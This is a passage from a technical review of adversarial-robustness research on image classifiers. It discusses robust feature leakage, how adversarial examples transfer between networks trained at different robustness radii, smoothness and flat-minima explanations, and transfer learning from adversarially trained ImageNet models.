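The control is necessary because random targets allow robust feature leakage. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, named the problem and estimated its size.

In a reply printed with Goh's comment, Ilyas and colleagues imagine a feature that equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that an adversary can shift by 0.1. With random labels, the perturbation raises the feature's correlation with the label from 0 to 0.1, which is small but in the right direction. If every cat is instead relabelled as a dog and every dog as a cat, the perturbation raises the correlation only from −1 to −0.9.

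The same reasoning shows how leakage depends on the break radius. Take a linear feature with usefulness ρ and break radius b, and suppose the whole perturbation, of size ε, goes into moving it towards the target. For two classes, its correlation with the new label (before any rescaling) is

$$\text{random targets: } \rho\,\frac{\varepsilon}{b} \qquad\qquad \text{swapped targets: } \rho\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{b} - 1\right)$$

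With random targets, every useful feature keeps some correlation, and features near the cut-off keep most of it. At ε = 0.5, a feature with a break radius of 0.6 counts as robust but retains 83% of its usefulness, while one with a break radius of 5 retains 10%. These percentages are upper limits, because a real perturbation has to act on many features at once. Swapped targets separate features at the cut-off, but those just below it contribute almost nothing. Still, unless break radii have a gap around ε, a network has no clearly separate set of "non-robust features" to learn.

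Goh measured leakage with ten linear features from a robust linear classifier for CIFAR-10, whose robustness at ℓ2 radius 0.25 he could verify exactly. He trained a linear classifier on these features alone, using the relabelled images of Ilyas and colleagues, and tested it on ordinary images. Its accuracy was 23.5% with random targets and 6.81% with shifted targets. The latter is below chance, so he found no leakage with shifted targets.

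Goh attributes 23.5% out of a total of 88% to leakage, but the 88% matches the result of Ilyas and colleagues on Restricted ImageNet. Their figure for CIFAR-10 is 63.3%, so leakage could account for a larger share than he suggests. He also calls his estimate a weak lower bound, because nonlinear robust features might leak more.

Leakage of this size could explain nearly all of the 21% to 27% accuracy that Springer and colleagues' network reaches on robustified CIFAR-10 images at radii of 1/128 and above. The case for Type B features on CIFAR-10 therefore depends on the control.

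### How strong the evidence for shared patterns is

On CIFAR-10, the control is only slightly more accurate than chance. Its accuracy is between 11.0% and 11.3% at radii from 1/32 to 1/8, and at most 16.6% at the other radii above 0. With 10,000 test images, sampling error is about 0.3 percentage points, so even 11% is probably not luck. Springer and colleagues rightly call the control a lower bound, since the misleading robust features lower its accuracy. They also attribute its weaker results at large radii to these features, but the control does slightly better at 1/2 than at 1/8.

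The control accuracies of 18% to 25% on ImageNet-9 may be no better than chance, though they seem to give stronger support when compared with the stated chance level of 11.1%. That level assumes a network that picks all nine classes equally often, but the classes differ greatly in size. They combine 203 of the original ImageNet categories, including 118 of dogs and three of frogs. ImageNet has at most about 1,300 training images per category, so a set of about 200,000 images can include only about 3,900 of frogs and cannot be balanced. If the test set has the same mix, always answering "dog" would be right 58% of the time, and naming the class of the random starting image would be right about 37% of the time.

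The robust network's results fit this explanation. On ImageNet-9 it scores about 42% at radii up to 1/32, while its CIFAR-10 counterpart scores 10% at the same radii. We can't tell how much of the other networks' accuracy reflects useful features without knowing how often they answered "dog".

The effect of the radius also differs between the two datasets. Springer and colleagues write that the accuracy of the network trained on non-robust features falls as ε rises, and explain that more robust networks have fewer useful features to pass on. On CIFAR-10, accuracy falls from 38.8% to 21.4%. On ImageNet-9, it rises to 30.5%, drops to 24.2% and ends at 31.4%, its highest value. Rebuilding may also have worked less well on ImageNet-9, where the robust network scores only 56.0% on images rebuilt at its own training radius, compared with 82.9% on the originals.

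A more basic objection is that robustified images may contain non-robust features for reasons unrelated to Type B. Crawford and colleagues found such features in robustified training images, then rebuilt the images again using the network trained on them. The new images looked like their starting images, as images rebuilt from a standard network do. Crawford and colleagues explain this by the entanglement that Springer and colleagues describe. But if the rebuilding fails to remove some non-robust features, a network that relies on them could beat chance without entanglement.

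Evidence from other training methods is less favourable to Type B features. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, trained networks on rebuilt images with four methods, three of which use no labels. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's output and compared its accuracy with the same method's accuracy on the original images. On CIFAR-10, images rebuilt from a robust network gave at least 79% of the original accuracy with every method, while images rebuilt from a standard network gave as little as 31%.

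Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for supervised classification and little else. If these features responded to parts of real dogs and cats, one might expect the other methods to use them too, but a method that uses no labels is unlikely to favour faint changes to the starting image over the image itself, which makes up most of what is visible. Li and colleagues also compared only two kinds of rebuilt image, so their results cannot show whether usefulness across methods changes gradually with the radius.

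### Moving the cut-off

A different approach is to change the radius that separates robust from non-robust features and see whether the results change. If many useful features break at radii between the old cut-off and a higher one, raising the cut-off should increase the number of useful features available to a network trained on non-robust features and reduce the number available to an adversarially trained one.

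Mouton and colleagues did this for medical images, including tissue slides, X-rays and ultrasound scans. In their main experiments, at ℓ∞ radius 4/255, adversarial training reduced accuracy on all five datasets, including from 88.6% to 76.1% on PathMNIST. On artificially corrupted images, such as blurred or noisy ones, the adversarially trained networks usually did better than the standard ones. On PathMNIST, they scored 45.8%, compared with 24.9% for the standard network. Networks trained only on non-robust features mostly fell to just above chance on the corrupted images.

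When Mouton and colleagues doubled the radius to 8/255, the adversarially trained networks became slightly less accurate on ordinary images. The networks trained on non-robust features gained a little accuracy on some datasets and lost more on others, but stayed well above chance on all of them. It is unclear from these mixed results whether many features lie between the two radii. Larger perturbations make more features available, but they also make the training images less like real ones. Mouton and colleagues also used only random targets, so some robust features may have leaked in.

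Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, covered the range in finer steps. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at every ℓ∞ radius from 0 to 12/255 and attacked each with PGD at several strengths. They also tested the networks on CIFAR-10-C, a set of images with common corruptions such as noise and weather effects. A selection of their accuracies:

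| Training radius | Clean images | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 8/255 | Common corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.6% | 18.2% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 66.0% |
| 1/255 | 88.3% | 71.8% | 41.5% | 7.7% | 81.8% |
| 2/255 | 88.8% | 77.9% | 56.4% | 19.4% | 82.0% |
| 4/255 | 88.1% | 79.1% | 65.5% | 36.2% | 80.2% |
| 8/255 | 84.6% | 76.7% | 68.5% | 48.8% | 75.5% |
| 12/255 | 83.5% | 71.0% | 65.2% | 52.5% | 69.4% |

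The first row is an unfair baseline because Sridhar and colleagues trained the standard network for 50 passes through the training data and the others for 200. The standard network's clean accuracy is about ten percentage points lower than that of Ilyas and colleagues' standard network. The shorter training alone may explain the apparent benefit of slight adversarial training on clean images.

Among the other networks, the best training radius depends on the attack: 4/255 for attacks at 2/255, 8/255 for attacks at 4/255, and 12/255, the largest radius tested, for attacks at 8/255. The paper recommends training at a radius somewhat larger than that of the expected attack, but no larger than necessary. For common corruptions, 2/255 is best.

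The accuracy of Sridhar and colleagues' networks is some evidence against the simplest two-group model. In the data of Tsipras and colleagues, which has one strong coordinate and many identical weak ones, a linear classifier trained at any ℓ∞ radius from 0.06 to about 0.9 uses only the strong coordinate, so its accuracy under a given attack is the same across that range. In Sridhar and colleagues' networks, accuracy under an attack at 8/255 rises with every step in training radius from 1/255 to 12/255. A gap between two groups could still lie outside that range. It could also lie within the range and go unnoticed, because deep networks, unlike the linear classifier, may shift weight gradually between groups instead of dropping one at once.

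## Why adversarial examples transfer best from slightly robust networks

Adversarial examples made for one network often fool others, so researchers can also use transfer to compare networks trained at different radii. Examples made for a slightly robust network fool other networks far more often than those made for a standard network, and usually more often than those made for a highly robust one. Some researchers think slightly robust networks learn the features that other networks share, while others attribute the effect to the shape of a network's loss around each image, but neither explanation requires features of intermediate robustness.

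### What a successful transfer measures

An attacker computes a perturbation using one network, the source, and then gives the altered image to another, the destination. An untargeted attack succeeds if the destination misclassifies the image in any way, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong class, out of 1,000 for ImageNet. Targeted transfer is stronger evidence that the two networks share features, because both must respond to the perturbation in the same way.

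For linear networks the connection is exact. If the source has weights w_s and the destination w_d, the most damaging ℓ2 perturbation of size r lies along w_s. It moves the destination's output by

$$r\,\frac{w_s\cdot w_d}{\|w_s\|_2} = r\,\|w_d\|_2\cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between the two weight vectors. The cosine is 1 if both networks weight their inputs in the same proportions. It can be well below 1 even for networks that use exactly the same features, if they weight them differently. Transfer thus depends on how much each network relies on a feature, as well as on which features it has.

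Nakkiran (2019) tested the connection in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* by building adversarial examples that do not transfer. Each step of the attack changed the image to push the prediction of the source network, a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, towards the target class while pushing the predictions of ten other networks towards the true class. Nakkiran then repeated the shifted-target experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, training a new network on the altered images with their target labels.

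| Attack | Success on the source | Success on a new network | New training: accuracy on true labels | New training: accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Modified, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Modified, ℓ2 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The new network also learned nothing useful about real images from the examples that did not transfer. In a reply published with the comment, Ilyas and colleagues note that this result fits the trend they had already found between how well examples transfer and how much a new network learns from them. They take it as further support for the link between transfer and features.

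However, by lowering the ten networks' loss on the true class, the modified attack could also add features of that class to the image, which would help the new network learn the shifted labels. The result therefore shows that an attack can avoid useful features of the target class, but not that its perturbations contain no features.

Nakkiran also criticises the definition of non-robust features, because for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data. Two networks can therefore agree on every natural image and still respond differently to perturbed ones, so adversarial examples may transfer poorly even between networks that have learned the same facts about dogs and cats.

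### The peak on ImageNet

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, measured how transfer depends on the radius used to train the source network adversarially. They used ten ResNet50 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, at ℓ2 radii of 0, 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 3 and 5. They gave each of 1,000 images, all from different classes, a random wrong class as its target. For each source network, they ran 300 attack steps within ℓ∞ radius 16/255, using random resizing, gradient blurring and momentum to make the perturbations less specific to that network.

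The training radii are much smaller than the attack. A 224 by 224 pixel image has 150,528 colour values. If these run from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 change of 0.1 spread evenly over them moves each value by about a fifteenth of one step on the 0-to-255 scale. The attack can move each value by up to 16 steps, giving an ℓ2 length of up to 24, which is large enough to overturn features that count as robust at any of the ten training radii.

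The destinations included eight convolutional networks, which pass small filters over the image, and several transformers, which divide the image into patches and relate each patch to all the others. Springer and colleagues also varied the loss that the attack optimises. The logit loss raises the source's raw score for the target class, while cross-entropy raises the target's probability, which also depends on the scores of the other classes. The table gives the targeted success rates for some of the destinations. The last two, ViT and CLIP, are transformers. ViT classifies images, and CLIP learned to match images with written descriptions.

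| Destination | Logit loss, source at 0 | at 0.1 | at 1 | Cross-entropy, source at 0 | at 0.1 | at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% | 9.6% | 59.4% | 69.3% |
| ResNet50V2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% | 4.6% | 45.8% | 66.6% |
| DenseNet121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% | 40.5% | 78.8% | 69.9% |
| NASNetLarge | 60.3% | 81.6% | 58.3% | 13.1% | 66.0% | 61.3% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% | 0.8% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
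| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 19.9% |

With the logit loss, adversarial examples from the source trained at 0.1 transfer best to all eight convolutional destinations. Similar architecture does not guarantee good transfer from a standard source. Adversarial examples from the standard ResNet50 succeed only 15.3% of the time against ResNet50V2, a variant of the same design, compared with 77.9% against DenseNet121.

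Springer and colleagues suggest that a single training radius, about 0.1, is best for attacking convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. But when the attack uses cross-entropy loss, the source network trained at radius 1 does better than the one trained at 0.1 on six of the eight convolutional destination networks. The networks and their features are the same whichever loss the attack uses, so the best radius cannot directly show where shared features break.

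Perturbations from a standard source network almost never transfer to destination networks adversarially trained at ℓ2 radius 3, even though the perturbations are larger than that radius. Transfer to these networks rises substantially as the source's own training radius grows.

### Matching whole representations

A targeted attack could succeed by changing only a few especially fragile features. To test for broader overlap, Springer and colleagues made images that imitate another image's whole representation. They took a target image x and a starting image y₀ from a different class, then looked for the perturbation

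$$\delta = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 16/255} \|g(x) - g(y_0+\delta)\|_2$$

where g maps an image to the source's representation layer. They did this for 10 target images and 990 starting images, which gave 9,900 altered images per source. They then fed each altered image and its target to the destination and computed the cosine similarity of the two representations. If the source and destination respond to the same patterns, images that look alike to the source should also look alike to the destination.

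This test resembles the one in the previous section, where test images were rebuilt, but that test put no limit on the size of the alterations and measured classification accuracy. The table shows the average cosine similarity for six destination networks. CCT is another transformer.

| Destination | Source at 0 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.333 | 0.417 | 0.528 | 0.520 | 0.486 | 0.383 | 0.333 |
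| ResNet50V2 | 0.284 | 0.379 | 0.497 | 0.510 | 0.484 | 0.380 | 0.321 |
| NASNetLarge | 0.356 | 0.452 | 0.541 | 0.482 | 0.437 | 0.315 | 0.271 |
| ViT | 0.066 | 0.109 | 0.195 | 0.206 | 0.203 | 0.120 | 0.086 |
| CCT | 0.048 | 0.109 | 0.202 | 0.248 | 0.241 | 0.144 | 0.093 |
| CLIP | 0.529 | 0.550 | 0.585 | 0.606 | 0.613 | 0.581 | 0.566 |

As the source's training radius grows, its similarity to every destination network rises and then falls. At a radius of 5, the source is no more similar to VGG16 than a standard source is, and it is less similar to NASNetLarge. Only changes within a row are informative, because two unrelated images can have similar representations in one network and very different ones in another. This difference between networks may fully explain CLIP's high values.

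Springer and colleagues conclude, as they did from the rebuilt test images, that standard networks share few features with each other, whereas a slightly robust network shares many with every standard network they tested. This explains why attacks from a slightly robust network can transfer widely without relying on a few fragile features that some target networks may lack.

The decline at larger radii may reflect incomplete attacks rather than a lack of shared features. A highly robust source is harder to perturb by design, so a perturbation of 16/255 may be too small to reproduce the target's representation even in the source. Incomplete attacks are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a standard network's accuracy on rebuilt test images also falls at larger radii, and those images were altered without a size limit.

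### Where the peak lies

On ImageNet, representation matching works best against convolutional networks when the source's training radius is between about 0.1 and 0.5. Against transformers, the best radii are mostly between 0.5 and 1. Springer and colleagues do not explain the difference. Transformers may rely more on robust features, so that a more robust source resembles them better. That would fit the very low success of standard sources against ViT and CLIP.

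The difference disappears on CIFAR-10, where cosine similarity peaks at a training radius of 0.03 or 0.05 for all ten destinations, including ViT and CLIP. ViT's similarity rises from 0.269 with a standard source to 0.375, then falls to 0.134 at radius 1. VGG16's rises only slightly, from 0.736 to 0.749, then falls to 0.638. The cause of the separate peaks on ImageNet is therefore not a general property of transformers.

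The peaks on the two datasets are closer than they appear from the radii, because CIFAR-10 images are much smaller. Spread evenly over an image, a radius of 0.03 to 0.05 on CIFAR-10 changes each pixel value by 0.14 to 0.23 on a 255-step scale, compared with 0.07 to 0.33 for a radius of 0.1 to 0.5 on ImageNet.

Springer and colleagues first saw the effect in a smaller experiment in February 2021, in the paper that introduced their rebuilt test sets. They computed ordinary PGD perturbations with ℓ2 length below 2 on ResNet50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, then tried them on standard networks of other designs. Targeted attacks from a standard source mostly failed, but those from a source trained with a radius of about 1/16 succeeded far more often. Untargeted attacks improved only slightly, and only for training radii up to 1/8. The results on ImageNet-9 were similar.

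The effect appears on several datasets and with simple and elaborate attacks. But the ImageNet results come from one source architecture, with one network per radius, because Springer and colleagues lacked the resources to train more.

### Shared features as an explanation

Springer and colleagues attribute the rise in transfer to the way standard networks learn features. An object such as a dog has many small parts that predict the label about equally well. Two standard networks may learn to respond to different parts, in which case a perturbation that fools one has little effect on the other. A slightly robust network cannot rely on the most fragile parts, and the features it learns instead tend to overlap with those of every standard network.

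They attribute the fall in transfer to the non-robust features that a source network stops using as its training radius grows. Standard destination networks still rely on these features, and an attack computed on the source leaves them unchanged. In February they suggested that the features that disappear might be those that respond to artefacts of the dataset. In June they wrote that smaller features are gradually thrown away. They present both ideas as speculation, and neither experiment tracks individual features from one radius to the next.

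The ensemble check by Crawford and colleagues supports part of this account. On CIFAR-10, almost none of the successful attacks at ℓ∞ radius 8/255 exploited weaknesses specific to one network. The transfer attacks on ImageNet use a larger radius, 16/255. If ImageNet networks behave similarly, nearly all of these attacks affect something that other networks also respond to. Targeted attacks from standard source networks would then transfer poorly because networks share some features but weight them differently, not because they share none.

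### Smoothness and gradient similarity

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, explain the peak without dividing features into groups. They argue that transfer depends mainly on two properties of the source:

- **Smoothness** is how slowly the gradient of the loss changes as the image changes. Zhang and colleagues measure it by the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the pixels, averaged over images. A smaller eigenvalue means a smoother network.
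- **Gradient similarity** is the cosine between the source's and the destination's loss gradients at the same image.

An attack follows the source network's gradient over many steps. If that gradient points in a similar direction to the destination network's, the attack starts in a direction that works against both. If the source is also smooth, that direction stays useful further from the original image. Zhang and colleagues adapt a theorem that gives a lower bound on the transfer success rate, and the bound rises with both gradient similarity and smoothness. The actual success rate may be well above the bound, so they also measure both properties in trained networks.

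Adversarial training should make a network smoother. If a training image x lies at a local minimum of the loss ℓ, and σ is the largest eigenvalue there, then for a small radius ε

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon} \ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma\,\varepsilon^2$$

Adversarial training lowers the loss on the perturbed image, so it penalises σ, and does so more strongly at larger radii. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, smoothness improved rapidly at small radii and then levelled off, while gradient similarity to normally trained target networks declined gradually as the radius grew. Together, these trends could produce the peak in transfer at small radii. The gain in smoothness would at first outweigh the small loss of similarity, but at larger radii similarity would keep falling with little further gain in smoothness.

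Gradient similarity is the more direct test of whether slightly robust networks share more features with standard ones. Zhang and colleagues compared standard ResNet18 and VGG16 networks on CIFAR-10 and found a similarity of 0.141. When they trained the ResNet18 adversarially at ℓ2 radius 0.01, the similarity was 0.002 lower. If slight robustness increased the overlap in features, one might expect a clear rise. But they measured similarity only at the unperturbed image, and two networks whose gradients differ there could still respond to many of the same patterns further away.

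Smoothness can also improve transfer without adversarial training. The table lists Zhang and colleagues' targeted success rates at ℓ∞ radius 8/255 for source networks trained in different ways.

| Training of the source | CIFAR-10, to VGG16 | ImageNette, to VGG16 | ImageNette, to MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.7% | 10.4% | 4.2% |
| Label smoothing, mild | 9.0% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| Adversarial training | 52.4% | 22.5% | 26.2% |
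| Penalty on the loss gradient | 62.8% | 33.6% | 34.1% |
| Penalty on the output gradients | 69.6% | 41.4% | 36.5% |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) | 65.7% | 28.1% | 12.6% |
| SAM and penalty on the output gradients | 77.6% | 50.0% | 41.4% |

Both penalties make the loss or the output less sensitive to changes in the pixels. SAM trains a network to keep its loss low even when its weights change slightly, without perturbing any images. On CIFAR-10, adversarial examples transfer better from SAM-trained networks than from adversarially trained ones, but on ImageNette this is true only for some destination networks.

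Smoothness alone does not make adversarial examples transfer well. Label smoothing, which moves some of the probability in each training label to the wrong classes, makes networks smoother but greatly reduces both gradient similarity and transfer. Across Zhang and colleagues' sources, smoothness and gradient similarity together account for 69% to 92% of the variation in untargeted success, depending on the destination and attack size. This correlation covers many training methods, so it doesn't prove that the two properties cause the peak in adversarial training.

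The best training radius also varies with the dataset and the size of the attack. On CIFAR-10, as attacks get larger, transfer correlates more strongly with smoothness and less strongly with gradient similarity. A larger attack moves the input further from the original image, where the initial gradient is a poorer guide.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the falling gradient similarity to the training data. As the radius grows, the perturbed training images look less like natural ones, so the source and destination models learn from increasingly different data. Several data augmentation methods also change the training data and usually reduce gradient similarity, which supports this explanation. But the fall could equally come from the source model giving less weight to fragile features, and the measurements do not separate the two causes.

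The smoothness and feature accounts may also be more similar than they seem. In a linear network with weights w, an ℓ2 adversary reduces the correct output by ε‖w‖₂, and the penalty on the output gradients adds a multiple of ‖w‖₂ to the training loss. Adversarial training and the gradient penalty therefore both discourage features that need large weights, which are the features with small break radii. So better transfer from a gradient penalty does not show that features are irrelevant.

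### Early stopping and flat minima

Ending a source network's training early also improves transfer. One explanation is that networks learn mainly robust features first and non-robust ones later, so a network whose training stops early has a larger share of robust features. *Going Further* (Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon, 2023) attributes this idea to three papers from 2021. One of them, by Chaoning Zhang, Philipp Benz and others, covers adversarial training as well as early stopping. Its title attributes poor transfer to "very non-robust features", which implies that some non-robust features are less robust than others.

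Gubri and colleagues tested this idea with the datasets that Ilyas and colleagues had built to contain mostly robust or mostly non-robust features. They trained one ResNet-50 source on each and measured its transfer to ten standard CIFAR-10 networks throughout training. If the explanation were right, the source trained on non-robust features should transfer better as it learns more of them. Instead, transfer from both sources peaked somewhere between epochs 50 and 100 of 150 and then declined. (An epoch is one pass through the training data.)

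Gubri and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, with a source trained on ordinary images and destinations trained on the special datasets. The same stage of the source's training was best for attacking every destination, whether it had learned mostly robust or mostly non-robust features. They reject the idea that early stopping works by favouring robust features over non-robust ones.

Their result is strong evidence against an explanation with only two kinds of feature. It is less informative about very non-robust features, because a dataset of mostly non-robust features may contain some that are much more fragile than others. A network could learn the less fragile ones first, and transfer would then peak early on this dataset as well. Crawford and colleagues also found non-robust features in images built the same way as the robust dataset, so that dataset is an imperfect comparison too.

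Gubri and colleagues instead link early stopping to the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights. Transfer suddenly improves when the learning rate drops, whether the drop comes at epoch 50, 75, 100 or 125, and then declines as training continues. With a constant learning rate, there is no peak. The loss also becomes less sensitive to changes in the weights when the learning rate drops. Gubri and colleagues propose that source networks in these regions of low sensitivity, called flat minima, learn more general representations.

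SAM looks for flat minima directly. With an unusually large neighbourhood of weights (radius 0.3 instead of the usual 0.05), it produced much better sources than standard training. Gubri and colleagues compared the methods at ℓ∞ radius 4/255, averaging over ten destinations:

| Training of the ResNet-50 source | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, full length | 17.8% | 56.1% |
| Standard, stopped early | 20.0% | 70.2% |
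| Slight adversarial training | 49.7% | 62.5% |
| SAM, large neighbourhood | 48.8% | 85.5% |

The gains differ in size, which suggests that early stopping and slight adversarial training work differently. On ImageNet, early stopping adds about 2 percentage points and slight adversarial training adds about 32. On CIFAR-10, early stopping adds 14 points and slight adversarial training adds 6. The evidence against a feature-based explanation of early stopping therefore doesn't refute that explanation for slight adversarial training.

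SAM's success shows that adversarial examples can transfer well from a source network that wasn't trained on perturbed images. SAM may still change which features a network learns. A ResNet-18 trained using SAM with the large neighbourhood was less accurate on ordinary ImageNet images than one trained the standard way (67.9% compared with 69.8%), so the improvement in transfer did not come from a better fit to the data.

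Nakkiran's comment includes an example in which early stopping keeps a network robust, even though the data contains no non-robust features. The images are almost entirely black or white, with pixel values centred on −1 or +1 and a little noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can resist ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 such images. The network was robust after one epoch, but once it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including nearly all the wrong ones, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its answer on almost every test image. Here the fragility comes from memorising wrong labels. Two networks that memorise different errors would have different weaknesses, and any training method that prevents such memorising could improve transfer between them.

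### Two groups of features can also produce a peak

Smoothness can explain why transfer rises at small training radii, however break radii are distributed. The fall at larger radii does not require a spectrum either. The two-coordinate data used earlier has one fragile feature, one robust feature and none in between, yet adversarial training on it gradually shifts weight from the fragile feature to the robust one. The table gives the gradient similarity, here the cosine between weight vectors, for source and destination models that rely on the fragile coordinate to different degrees.

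| Source's weight on the fragile coordinate, relative to the robust one | Standard destination (weight 10) | Intermediate destination (weight 2.0) | Robust destination (weight 0.87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (training radius close to 0) | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| 3.9 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| 2.0 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 0.87 (largest training radius) | 0.73 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

As the source becomes more robust, its similarity to a standard destination falls slowly at first and then faster, roughly as gradient similarity does in real networks. If the source also becomes much smoother at small radii, as Zhang and colleagues observed, transfer would rise and then fall. The robust destination behaves like adversarially trained networks on ImageNet, which become easier to attack as the source becomes more robust. A destination that depends less on the fragile coordinate is most similar to a more robust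 source, so two groups of features could also explain why transfer to transformers peaks at a larger radius than transfer to convolutional networks.

On ImageNet, cosine similarity falls again between training radii of 3 and 5 for all 12 destinations that Springer and colleagues tested. If there were only two groups of features, one might expect similarity to level off once the source had dropped the fragile group, because further robustness would make no difference. The continued fall fits a spectrum of features, some of which break only at large radii. But it could also occur because the source is still shifting weight between two groups, or because it has become too robust for a 16/255 attack to reproduce the target's representation.

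We can't tell these possibilities apart because the attacks are too large. Zhang and colleagues' smallest attack on CIFAR-10 has an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, so its ℓ2 length can be 0.87, while the best training radii in Springer and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments are below 0.1. An attack of that size can overturn both a feature with a break radius of 0.05 and one with a break radius of 0.5, so we can't tell from its success which of them the two networks share.

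## Reusing slightly robust networks for new tasks

Researchers can use transfer learning to compare networks without attacking them. They take a network trained on one task, usually ImageNet, and reuse it for another, such as telling car models apart. If a slightly robust network does better on the new task than a standard one, adversarial training has changed either which features the network has or how easily a new classifier can use them. The best radius for adversarial training varies from almost 0 to 3 depending on the task. A spectrum of feature robustness could explain this variation, but so could a split into two groups.

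### Two ways to reuse a network

One way to reuse a network is to freeze it and train only a new final layer on the outputs of its representation layer. Accuracy then depends on features the network already has. The other way is to fine-tune all the weights on the new task. This takes more compute and usually gives higher accuracy, but we learn less about the original features because fine-tuning can change them.

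Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, tried both ways on 12 image datasets. They trained four sizes of ResNet on ImageNet at ten ℓ2 radii from 0 to 5, the same radii that Springer and colleagues later compared in their transfer attacks. ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy fell from 75.8% at radius 0 to 74.8% at 0.1, 70.4% at 1 and 56.1% at 5. Earlier work had found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy transfer better, which suggested that the robust networks would do worse on new tasks.

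The slightly robust networks often did better. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy with a new final layer at six of the ten radii, and the best radius out of all ten.

| New task | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 5 | Best radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.6% | 85.4% | 91.1% | 92.9% | 94.8% | 94.2% | 3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.9% | 65.6% | 74.2% | 77.1% | 79.4% | 78.2% | 3 |
| Aircraft models | 37.3% | 38.8% | 41.6% | 41.8% | 39.3% | 37.7% | 1 |
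| Caltech-101 (objects) | 89.0% | 90.5% | 91.0% | 91.1% | 87.4% | 84.4% | 1 |
| Car models | 44.5% | 46.2% | 47.3% | 45.6% | 40.3% | 36.3% | 0.5 |
| Bird species | 48.4% | 49.2% | 47.5% | 45.4% | 37.1% | 31.0% | 0.1 |
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 82.2% | 82.1% | 81.2% | 79.7% | 75.4% | 71.1% | 0.05 |
| Food | 65.5% | 65.0% | 64.2% | 62.9% | 58.9% | 55.8% | 0.05 |
| Pet breeds | 90.9% | 91.1% | 89.6% | 87.8% | 82.5% | 76.7% | 0.03 |
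| Textures | 68.1% | 68.2% | 65.2% | 64.0% | 59.6% | 57.7% | 0.01 |
| Scenes | 54.7% | 53.5% | 53.4% | 51.9% | 49.3% | 46.8% | 0.01 |
| Flowers | 91.3% | 91.3% | 90.5% | 89.7% | 86.5% | 83.9% | 0 |

The gains on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are large and build up steadily. For the last seven tasks in the table, the best robust network beats the standard one by less than a percentage point, except on textures. There, accuracy jumps from 68.1% to 70.2% at radius 0.01, then falls to 67.5% at 0.03. Jumps like that look like noise, so the exact best radii for these tasks mean little.

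When Salman and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights, the differences between robust and standard networks shrank. The best robust network reached 98.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 89.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 97.7% and 86.2% for the best standard one. They give the best radius for CIFAR-100 as 1, which fits these results, but when they trained only a new final layer, the best radius was 3 for all four architectures.

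In the widest architecture, training at a radius of only 0.01 raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 79.8% to 89.9%. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over an ImageNet image, changes each pixel value by less than a hundredth of one step on the 0-to-255 scale. Accuracy changed by 2.5 points or less in the three smaller architectures, so the jump is at least as likely to come from something peculiar to the widest standard network as from a large group of extremely fragile features.

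### Why the best radius varies

Salman and colleagues suggest that the best training radius depends on how fine the differences between the classes are. They imagine a dataset in which one pixel is 0 for one class and δ for the other, and all other pixels are 0. A standard network can separate the classes however small δ is, but a network trained to ignore changes larger than δ cannot. (It already fails once the training radius passes δ/2, the pixel's break radius.) Tasks that depend on fine detail, such as recognising bird species, would need a small training radius.

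Image size matters for the same reason. Enlarging CIFAR images to ImageNet size makes them about seven times as wide and as tall, so each pixel becomes about 49. This multiplies ℓ2 distances by about seven, so a radius of 3 on the enlarged image corresponds to roughly 0.4 on the original.

To test the idea, Salman and colleagues shrank the images in every dataset to CIFAR size and enlarged them again. With a new final layer on ResNet-50, the best radius became 3 for nine of the datasets, 1 for birds and pets, and 5 for textures. This supports their explanation, though they do not regard it as conclusive. Shrinking an image also deletes its fine detail, which hurts a standard network most. On pets, the standard network's accuracy fell from 90.9% to 54.0%, while the accuracy of the network trained at radius 3 fell only from 82.5% to 69.4%. Robust networks might do better because the remaining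 differences between classes are larger, or because the detail that fragile features detect is gone.

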